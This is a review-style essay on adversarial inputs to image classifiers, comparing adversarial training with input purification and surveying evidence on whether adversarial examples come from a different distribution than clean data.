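# Does robustness require training on adversarial inputs, or can inputs be cleaned instead?

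## What is an adversarial input, and what counts as a defence?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layered functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label, if someone chooses the change to maximise the network's error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

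A picture altered in this way is an adversarial input (often called an "adversarial example" in the literature). There are two main kinds of defence. Adversarial training generates adversarial inputs against the classifier as it learns and trains it to label them correctly. Purification cleans every input before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The argument for purification is that if adversarial inputs lie outside the clean distribution (the distribution of unaltered pictures that the training and test data come from), a good model of that distribution might be able to move them back into it.

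### The definition and the budget

Write x for an unaltered input, y for its true label and f for the classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x′ as adversarial when two conditions hold:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

D is a measure of distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An attacker may accept any wrong label or may want a particular one. For example, a malware writer needs a detector to label the program harmless.

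Without a budget, an attacker could paste in a picture of something else, and the classifier would be right to change its label. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) account for this by treating a human annotator as a second classifier and requiring that an adversarial input change the machine's label but not the person's. Asking a person about every candidate change is impossible, so in practice researchers use a small ε instead.

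Measuring how far an altered input is from the original requires a norm, a rule for turning thousands of small changes into one number. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Each number is on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the scale.

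The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 budget is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. This lets the attacker move one number by half its range, or every number by about 2.3 levels. Moving every number by the full 8 levels would give an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. The two budgets permit different attacks, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both for the CIFAR-10 sections of its public leaderboard of robust models.

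Neither norm matches human sight very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person yet produces a large L2 distance, while faint noise on a smooth surface is easy to spot but produces a small one. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real threats, and that a model that resists small norm-bounded changes may still fail against other attacks. They still defend the budgets, arguing that a model that cannot resist even these changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. That seems a fair reason to use the test, as long as nobody takes a pass as proof that a model is safe in general.

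Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing that ideal figure is impractical for most models. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves such problems efficiently in general) even for a network with a single layer. Evaluators instead attack the model as hard as they can and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Certified robustness uses a proof that no change to a given input within the budget alters the prediction. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true figure. Below, "robust accuracy" means accuracy under the strongest attack that anybody has tried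 within the budget.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. Under attack, the network misclassifies roughly a fifth of the pictures it otherwise gets right. The best undefended classifier in the same comparison reaches 99.5% on clean pictures.

### How an attack finds the change

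Training uses the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the true label, to adjust each weight and reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the picture instead. This gradient shows, for each of the picture's 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering that number would increase the loss.

The simplest attack takes one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

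x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The attack changes every number in the picture by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss L. This takes about as much computation as one training step on one picture, and it is often enough to fool an undefended model. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single step assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, which it generally does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

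xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

"Proj" pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots. For L-infinity, that means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. Attackers often restart from several random points inside the budget and keep the best result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes another family of attacks, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, that search for the smallest change that succeeds by balancing the loss against the size of the change.

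### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks need the gradient, so they need the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and knows how the defence works has white-box access. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) let the attacker know the distribution of any random numbers a defence uses, but not the particular draw.

A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries and sometimes with only a label instead of probabilities. The attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and try the resulting inputs on the target. Szegedy and colleagues' finding suggests that these inputs may also fool the target. Alternatively, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and observing the output. Mucsányi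 and colleagues calculate that this takes 120,001 queries for a single gradient on a 200 by 200 colour picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the same calculation gives 3,073 queries.

Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, and researchers use the term loosely. In work on purification, it usually means that the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier in front of it. This favours the defender, because the attacker builds a change that fools the bare classifier but isn't designed to survive the cleaning. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the enemy knows the mechanism and keeps secret only something that the defender can easily replace and the enemy cannot extract, such as a key. Fresh random numbers for each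 input also meet these conditions.

Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that the white-box attacker is realistic, because someone who can read a company's weights and alter pixels inside its data stream could just as well change the prediction directly. The group would prefer work on physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs. This is a persuasive account of which attacks are likely, but white-box tests are still useful. As Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

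### Why each defence needs its own attack

One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so anyone proposing a defence has to make it credible that no attack will succeed. Running existing attacks with their default settings is poor evidence of this, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. A credible evaluation therefore requires an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence after that defence has been fully specified.

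Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a property that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs still exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In response, researchers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

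AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. A model can accidentally defeat the usual loss if its raw output scores are so large that the gradient rounds to zero, even though dividing all the scores by a constant would restore the gradient without changing any predictions. The second loss was included to avoid this problem. The third attack, FAB, seeks the smallest change to the input that fools the model. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradient. On RobustBench, each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It produced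 a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

They offer AutoAttack only as a minimal test, though, so they disagree with Tramèr and colleagues less than the two papers' slogans suggest. Croce and colleagues, who use AutoAttack in RobustBench, exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks can fail on these models even when they are no more robust. Many purifiers add random noise or run such a loop. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard in the field, is therefore little help in judging purification, and an AutoAttack score for a purifier deserves more suspicion than the same score for an ordinary network.

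### Changing the model or cleaning the input

Adversarial training replaces f with a new f whose weights minimise the loss under the worst change within the budget. The new network takes the same inputs as the old one and runs in the same way. Purification keeps f and places a purifier g in front, so that the system computes f(g(x)), in the notation of Athalye and colleagues. The purifier has two jobs. On a clean picture it should do almost nothing, g(x) ≈ x, or clean accuracy will suffer. On an adversarial picture it should remove enough of the change that f(g(x′)) = y. (Bunzel counts detectors, which flag suspicious inputs, as a further family. They do not try to recover the right label.)

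A white-box attacker can treat f(g(x)) as a single classifier. Showing that g removes changes made against f is therefore not enough to show that the defence works. It is harder to establish whether small changes exist that fool the combined classifier, and whether an attacker can find them.

To pull a picture back towards the clean distribution, g needs information about that distribution, usually from a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new samples like them. Autoregressive models generate a picture one value at a time, each conditional on the values before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that the model assigns to a picture, so these models can score inputs as well as generate them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, against a second network trained to distinguish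 those pictures from real ones. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial inputs. A standard GAN doesn't provide a probability for a given picture. Diffusion models learn to undo the gradual addition of noise, and generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. They can also score an input, but only through a bound on its probability or a slower, approximate calculation. A purifier needs a model that can score inputs if it looks for improbable ones, but not if it only replaces the input with a nearby generated picture.

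### What "requires" could mean

The claim that robustness requires training on adversarial inputs can mean that it is logically impossible for a classifier to be robust without it. This is false if robustness only means that attacks don't lower accuracy. A program that answers "cat" to every picture has had no training, yet on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy and clean accuracy are both 10%. The claim therefore needs to specify a robust accuracy at a stated attack budget, together with a respectable clean accuracy. Even then, a single counterexample would refute it, however slow or expensive to run that system was.

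More often, people seem to mean that training on adversarial inputs is necessary in practice. They accept that other methods may exist in principle, but hold that no other practical method has produced useful robustness. A counterexample would have to be a usable system that has withstood serious adaptive attacks, with no part trained on adversarial inputs. If the purifier g learned from adversarial inputs, then f(g(x)) is not a counterexample, even if f itself was left unchanged.

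The claim may instead be only that adversarial training is the best method known, a comparison whose result can change with the date, the dataset and the budget. Croce and Hein's 2020 statement that adversarial training was one of the few approaches nobody had yet defeated supports only this weaker claim. Mądry and colleagues use stronger-sounding wording, writing that it is "necessary to augment" ordinary training if models are to be reliably robust. This rules out only ordinary training on its own, and leaves open whether the addition has to consist of adversarial inputs.

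## Do adversarial inputs come from a different distribution?

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) note that accuracy drops when the distribution shifts, and that some researchers see adversarial inputs as an example of this. The argument for purifying inputs depends on this view.

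Most of the evidence supports only the claim that some test can distinguish clean inputs from those produced by the attacks people have tried so far. Purification needs something close to a stronger claim, that this is true of every successful attack, including one by someone who has studied the test. This is because a white-box attacker will use whichever attack the purifier handles worst.

### Comparing batches of inputs

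A two-sample test takes two sets of data and estimates how likely it is that one distribution produced both. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied such a test to batches of clean and adversarial inputs. Their measure of difference was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(A, B) = max over h in H of [average of h over A − average of h over B]

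A and B are the two batches, and H is a family of functions that each turn an input into a number. The MMD is large if some function in H has a very different average on A than on B. It misses any difference between the batches that doesn't change the average of a function in H, so the choice of H matters. Grosse and colleagues used the family defined by a Gaussian kernel, a standard formula for similarity that gives higher values to inputs that are closer together.

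Two batches from the same distribution also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the group resampled the data 10,000 times. They then calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches come from the same distribution, and rejected a common distribution when it fell below 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if the p-value was below 0.05 in all 200 repetitions of the test.

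On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the test detected FGSM, the one-step attack, from 50 adversarial inputs. However, FGSM was allowed to make large changes, of up to 0.275 per pixel, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. The test needed 100 inputs to detect JSMA, an attack that changes only the few pixels that most influence the output. It failed to detect an attack on a decision tree, even with 500 inputs. That attack changed one pixel on average.

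The MMD values fit this pattern. Clean training and test pictures had an MMD of 0.105. FGSM raised it to 0.603 and JSMA to 0.14, while the value for the decision-tree attack was 0.1. Mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306 without any attack, so the defender can conclude from a rejection that something about the batch has changed, but not that anyone has attacked it. The test's confidence also fell when the group mixed clean inputs into the adversarial batch, and the test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial.

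Grosse and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the distributions must differ. They distinguish the real distribution of a class from the approximation that a classifier learns from limited data. They argue that adversarial inputs cannot follow the learned distribution, because the classifier would then label them correctly.

This argument doesn't establish the strong claim. The researchers themselves say that adversarial inputs are consistent with the real distribution of their class, since an altered picture of a seven is still a picture of a seven. At most, the argument shows that adversarial inputs differ from what the classifier has learned. But the two-sample test compares adversarial inputs with training pictures, which are drawn from the real distribution. The case for a detectable difference therefore depends on the experiments, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote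 that their approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks.

### Training a detector

A defender usually has to judge inputs one at a time. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a second network to distinguish clean pictures from adversarial versions of them. This detector was more than 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

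Detection accuracy depended heavily on the attack. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on FGSM pictures with a budget of 0.03 (about 8 levels out of 255) caught 99.97% of new FGSM pictures with the same budget and all of those with larger budgets, but only 0.3% of those with a budget of 0.01. Changes that small can still cause many errors. In *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), FGSM with a budget of 2 levels (about 0.008) cut the accuracy of a different, undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92% to 33%.

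The detector also failed when the attack method changed. When trained on only FGSM or only JSMA, it didn't catch the other, but a detector trained on both caught both. Gong and colleagues compare the distance between the two sets of adversarial pictures to the distance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each attack method, and perhaps each budget, therefore has its own distribution, so it is misleading to speak of a single adversarial one.

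Grosse and colleagues found a similar problem, but only in one direction. They gave an MNIST classifier an eleventh label for adversarial inputs. When trained on JSMA inputs, the classifier gave this label to between 77% and more than 99% of FGSM inputs, depending on the perturbation budget. When trained on FGSM inputs, it gave the label to fewer than 10% of JSMA inputs and misclassified the rest.

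### Testing one picture against a generative model

Both of these detectors learned from examples of attacks. Song and colleagues tried to avoid this by training PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, only on clean pictures. They based a test on the probability the model assigned to an input, hypothesizing that adversarial inputs mostly lie where the clean distribution has low probability.

The probability of a picture is hard to interpret by itself, so the test uses its rank. Let N be the number of training pictures, and let T be the number of them that PixelCNN considers no more probable than the new input. The p-value is

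p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Suppose someone submits a picture of a cat, and only 249 training pictures are equally or less probable. Then its p-value is 250/50,001, or about 0.005. A new picture from the clean distribution would rank this low about once in 200 times, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 flags the cat picture. If 19,999 training pictures were equally or less probable, the p-value would be about 0.4 and the picture would pass. The test also flags about 5% of clean pictures.

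These p-values are exact only if a clean input is interchangeable with the training pictures, but PixelCNN was trained on those pictures and not on the input. If it had memorised them, it would give them unusually high probabilities, and every new picture would look suspicious. Song and colleagues checked for this and found that the p-values of clean test pictures were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

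The test is sensitive because small differences add up over a whole picture. The average clean CIFAR-10 test picture scores 3.0 bits per dimension. This score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the picture's probability, divided by the number of colour values, 3,072. Increasing the score by 1%, to 3.03, adds about 92 bits in total and makes the picture less probable by a factor of around 10²⁷. A change of a few levels per value, too faint for a person to notice, can therefore move a picture a long way down the ranking.

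Song and colleagues generated attacks with a budget of 8 levels against an ordinary classifier. The p-values for FGSM and for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, were concentrated near zero. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for small changes, shifted the p-values less, but still clearly. PixelCNN used no information about the classifier or the attacks.

This is better evidence than a trained detector provides, because the test needs only one input and no examples of attacks. It still supports only the modest claim, because these attacks targeted only the classifier and didn't try to keep the picture's probability high. Random noise also produced low p-values while reducing accuracy far less, so a low p-value doesn't prove that an input is an attack.

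### Do separate statistics mean separate distributions?

Adversarial training provides further evidence. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance across the current batch of pictures, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances for later use on single pictures. If a batch mixes two very different kinds of picture, the shared mean and variance may not suit either kind.

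In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found what looked like this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained networks against PGD with a budget of 16 levels and tested them with a 2,000-step version that pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained on both clean and adversarial pictures reached 20.9% robust accuracy. Removing the clean pictures from training raised this to 39.2%, which would be surprising if clean pictures were simply extra data.

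Their explanation was that clean and adversarial pictures come from two different domains. To test it, they added the clean pictures back to training but gave each kind its own normalisation layers and shared the rest of the network. Robust accuracy with the adversarial layers was 38.3%, nearly as high as when training without clean pictures. With the clean layers, accuracy on clean pictures was 0.4 points higher than an ordinary network's 78.9%. The running means and variances were also larger in the adversarial layers.

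*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which introduced the AdvProp training method, also uses an auxiliary normalisation layer for adversarial pictures, for the same reason. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports the two-domain reading by comparing a network trained only on clean pictures with one trained only on adversarial pictures. Their normalisation statistics in the fifteenth layer differed considerably. This comparison is weaker than Xie and Yuille's because two separately trained networks have different weights and could produce different statistics even from identical pictures.

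*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) disputes the view that clean and adversarial inputs come from two different domains. It measures the gap between their statistics with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The statistics differed much less between the clean and adversarial batch normalization layers than the learned scales and shifts did. Separate layers may therefore help mainly because they give the network extra parameters for each kind of input.

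The same paper compares adversarial changes with random noise of equal size, using a network trained on clean pictures. The adversarial changes reduced accuracy far more, but the gap from clean pictures was about the same for both.

The disagreement with Xie and Yuille is partly about method. They judged the difference from a plot of 20 randomly chosen channels in a network trained on both kinds of picture. The later measurement quantifies the gap and includes the noise for comparison, so it is better evidence of whether the gap is unusual. Still, a result from one network trained on clean pictures doesn't rule out a larger gap on ImageNet with a budget of 16 levels.

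*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) separates the layers for clean and adversarial pictures during training, because mixed batches cause trouble, but its finished network classifies both with the same set. It also notes that the earlier designs need an oracle to choose the right layers for each input, which a deployed system doesn't have. If one set of layers can serve both, the domains can't be so far apart that a network has to treat them separately.

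More basically, normalisation statistics are poor evidence about how probable an adversarial picture is, because they describe values inside the network under attack, and an attack works by changing those values. They are also averages over many pictures, which can differ even when most individual pictures would pass for clean. They may well still explain why mixed training goes badly.

Xie and Yuille supported their two-domain proposal with their own experiments and by citing five papers whose detectors could separate adversarial pictures from clean ones. Attackers had already defeated the detectors in three of those papers.

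### Detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers, including those of Grosse and colleagues and Gong and colleagues. They first tested the detectors against an attacker unaware of them, the easiest case for the defender. Even then, six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed, mostly because the original tests had used weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA.

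The two-sample test was one of these. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images, either with 100 MNIST images or with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This doesn't prove that the distributions are the same. Carlini and Wagner note that MMD, the measure the test uses, can in theory detect any difference, but researchers have to approximate it in practice. They therefore conclude that statistical tests will not detect adversarial inputs "without significant modification".

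Later researchers have looked for such modifications. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defends the test in its title and cites work on kernels learned by deep networks, which could replace a fixed Gaussian kernel. *USAD* (2026) continues the work on statistical detection and cites a paper on generating adversarial inputs to evade statistical detectors. A better test could well show that the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves statistical traces. That would strengthen the modest claim, but the next attacker could design inputs to evade the new test too.

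Carlini and Wagner did this with the detectors they studied. For Gong and colleagues' detector, they combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra label, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the detector flags the input. They then attacked this function as they would an ordinary classifier, aiming for one of the normal labels. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time, and the detector raised the average L2 size of the change to the input only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5%.

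Gong and colleagues had reported that their detector withstood a second round of attack, in which they took pictures that already fooled the classifier and altered them to try to fool the detector as well. The attack on the joint function instead searches from the start for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector, and such changes turned out to be easy to find.

Another of the failed detectors relied on a real statistical difference that came from a quirk of the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial MNIST pictures put unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which clean pictures vary least. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which a typical attack changes slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.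 Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the last principal components unchanged.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times while randomly switching off parts of it, and flagged inputs on which the answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks that did not account for it. It still detected 60% of the inputs from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it. They then changed the loss so that the input had to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as before, but the changes were still imperceptible. They consider this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not break completely.

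Carlini and Wagner conclude that researchers know of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. The failure of ten detection methods cannot prove that no such property exists, but it undermines the usual argument for one. Even if some test can catch each known attack, a single test may not catch them all, and the attacker can choose an attack after the defender has committed to a test.

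### Probable is not the same as normal

PixelDefend's test was not among the ten. To pass it, an attacker has to control the probability that PixelCNN assigns to an input. A likely weakness is that an input more probable than every training picture has T = N and therefore p = 1, the least suspicious value possible. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning that changes that lower a picture's probability are easier to detect than changes that raise it.

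This is a problem because, with thousands of dimensions, a very probable input need not be a normal one. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 3,072 times, once for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, the most probable single sequence is all heads. That sequence is more than 10²⁰⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with the expected 1,843 heads, but nobody will ever see it, because there are so many more sequences with about 1,843 heads. A rank test on probability would still give it the best possible score. Song and colleagues warn of the same problem in their cleaning step, where changing pictures too freely would turn them all into the single most probable image, and the classifier would then mislabel most of them.

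A defender could flag inputs whose probability is too high as well as too low. This would catch the all-heads sequence, but not 1,843 heads followed by 1,229 tails, which has the expected probability but looks nothing like a series of coin tosses. An attacker who can adjust 3,072 input values has many ways to change them while keeping a single score in the normal range.

An attack can raise a density score even when it isn't designed to. Another detector that Carlini and Wagner studied measured how close a picture's features, taken from the classifier's last hidden layer, were to those of training pictures with the same predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial picture scored higher than the original 80% of the time, although the attack was designed without regard to the detector. A likely reason is that the attack pushes the features towards the middle of the wrong class. The result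 shows that adversarial inputs don't always have low density under a sensible measure, but it doesn't show that PixelCNN's pixel probabilities would behave the same way, because this score was based on features.

The strong claim holds for a given test only if the classifier makes no errors, within the attacker's budget, on inputs that the test accepts. Song and colleagues' undefended network gets 8% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong, while a threshold of 0.05 flags only about 5% of clean pictures. Even if every flagged picture were one of the errors, about 3% of all clean pictures would pass the test and still get the wrong label. These are ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but they show that the accepted region already contains errors an attacker could look for. A purifier that moves pictures towards higher probability relies on the same score as the test, so it will probably change little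 in an adversarial picture that already scores well.

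## Does that difference explain the errors?

Song and colleagues propose that classifiers mislabel adversarial pictures mainly because the pictures are improbable. A classifier has had few training pictures from that low-probability region, so it does badly there, much as a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits would do badly on photographs of house numbers. If they are right, a purifier that makes a picture probable again removes the cause of the error. Otherwise, the purified picture could be probable and still get the wrong label.

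### Random noise is improbable too

As a control, they also added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, changing each colour value by a whole number between −8 and 8. PixelCNN scored 9,874 of the 10,000 noisy pictures above 4.5 bits per dimension, but only 175 of the clean ones. A higher score means a less probable picture. An undefended ResNet, a common type of image network, still labelled 87% of the noisy pictures correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. Its accuracy was 15% under FGSM with a budget of 8 levels.

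The comparison slightly understates the effect of noise, because the noise changes each value by only about 4 levels on average, half as much as FGSM. But Song and colleagues also tried noise of up to 16 levels, which moves a picture further in L2 distance than the 8-level attack does, and the ResNet still classified 76% of the pictures correctly.

Noise and attacks differ mainly in direction. Suppose for simplicity that the loss changes linearly with each of the 3,072 colour values and that all of them affect it equally. FGSM's changes all raise the loss, so their effects add up. Noise raises the loss through some values and lowers it through others, so its effects mostly cancel. Under these assumptions, FGSM raises the loss about 90 times as much as typical noise of up to 8 levels.

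Song and colleagues attribute the result to inductive bias, the tendency of a type of model to extend what it has learned in some ways and not others. Many networks happen to handle noise well, but the data doesn't require them to. To prove this, they describe a classifier that gives the ResNet's label to any picture below 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label to the rest. Its accuracy would be about 90.6% on clean pictures and 11% on noisy ones.

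The example shows that good accuracy on clean pictures guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on improbable ones, but it doesn't show that improbability causes the errors. If a network classifies one kind of improbable picture correctly and fails on another, improbability can't explain the difference. At most, improbability allows errors, and something else determines where they occur. Purification might still work if this weaker claim is true, provided that the probable region contains few errors within an attacker's reach.

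### Errors among perfectly normal inputs

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so it is hard to be sure that a given adversarial picture is improbable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, avoided this problem by inventing a dataset. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn uniformly from one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point came from.

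They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after every step to keep it on its own sphere. The altered point therefore keeps its true label and is exactly as probable as the original. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

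A simpler network in the same paper shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and the network makes no errors at all if every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although more than half of its coefficients were outside that range. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random input, but an attacker can prevent this by moving the input along the axes where the coefficients are worst. With 50 million training points, every coefficient was within the range and no adversarial inputs remained.

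Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If it is correct on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

d ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n)

Here n is the number of dimensions, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, and O means "up to a constant factor". With that factor set to 1, as in the curve the researchers plot, an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives a distance of about 0.1. Doubling the distance would require reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000. The distance is so small because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small patch of errors around a pole extends almost to where most points are.

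So a purifier that looks for a more probable input has nothing to correct on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs there have no identifying characteristic. Robustness is still possible, since the limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method of constructing features separates the spheres almost perfectly, with or without an attack, using a modest amount of data.

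This may not carry over well to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the distribution but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force MNIST errors to be as close as they are.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested directly whether adversarial pictures leave the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural inputs are supposed to lie. They knew the manifold exactly for one dataset because they had generated its pictures by shifting, rotating and stretching the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. After attacking a classifier with PGD, they searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial picture, and it was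 almost always the original picture. Ordinary attacks therefore leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. A rougher test on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

This suggests that moving each picture to the nearest point on the manifold would undo the attack if the font and letter were known, since the search kept both fixed at their true values. A real purifier isn't given the letter, so it could move the picture to the wrong one.

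Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold. They changed the inputs to a generative model trained on a single class, rather than the pixels, so that the result stayed a plausible member of that class. They found errors on every dataset they tried. The changes that caused them were visible and meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8, and were harder to find than ordinary attacks. More training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold, but ordinary attacks on normally trained networks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search.

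A purifier can't be expected to correct such mistakes. They may matter less under a small pixel budget, since they usually require larger changes, but they do occur in real defences. Defense-GAN, for example, purifies pictures with a GAN, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial inputs among the pictures its generator can produce.

### A boundary that clings to the pictures

If most attacks leave the manifold, we still need to explain why there are so many errors just outside it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains them by how the boundary between two classes develops during training. If all natural pictures lay on a flat sheet in the middle of a room, with cats in some places and guacamole in others, the boundary would be a second, flexible sheet. Training would first pull this sheet very close to the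 pictures, then press shallow dimples into it so that it passed just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The dimples would be enough to label every natural picture correctly, and they would be easier to make than a vertical wall between all the cats and all the guacamole.

An attacker only has to move a cat picture a tiny distance straight down, through the boundary, to make the classifier label it guacamole. The nearest real picture of guacamole is far away across the sheet. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and look like noise rather than guacamole.

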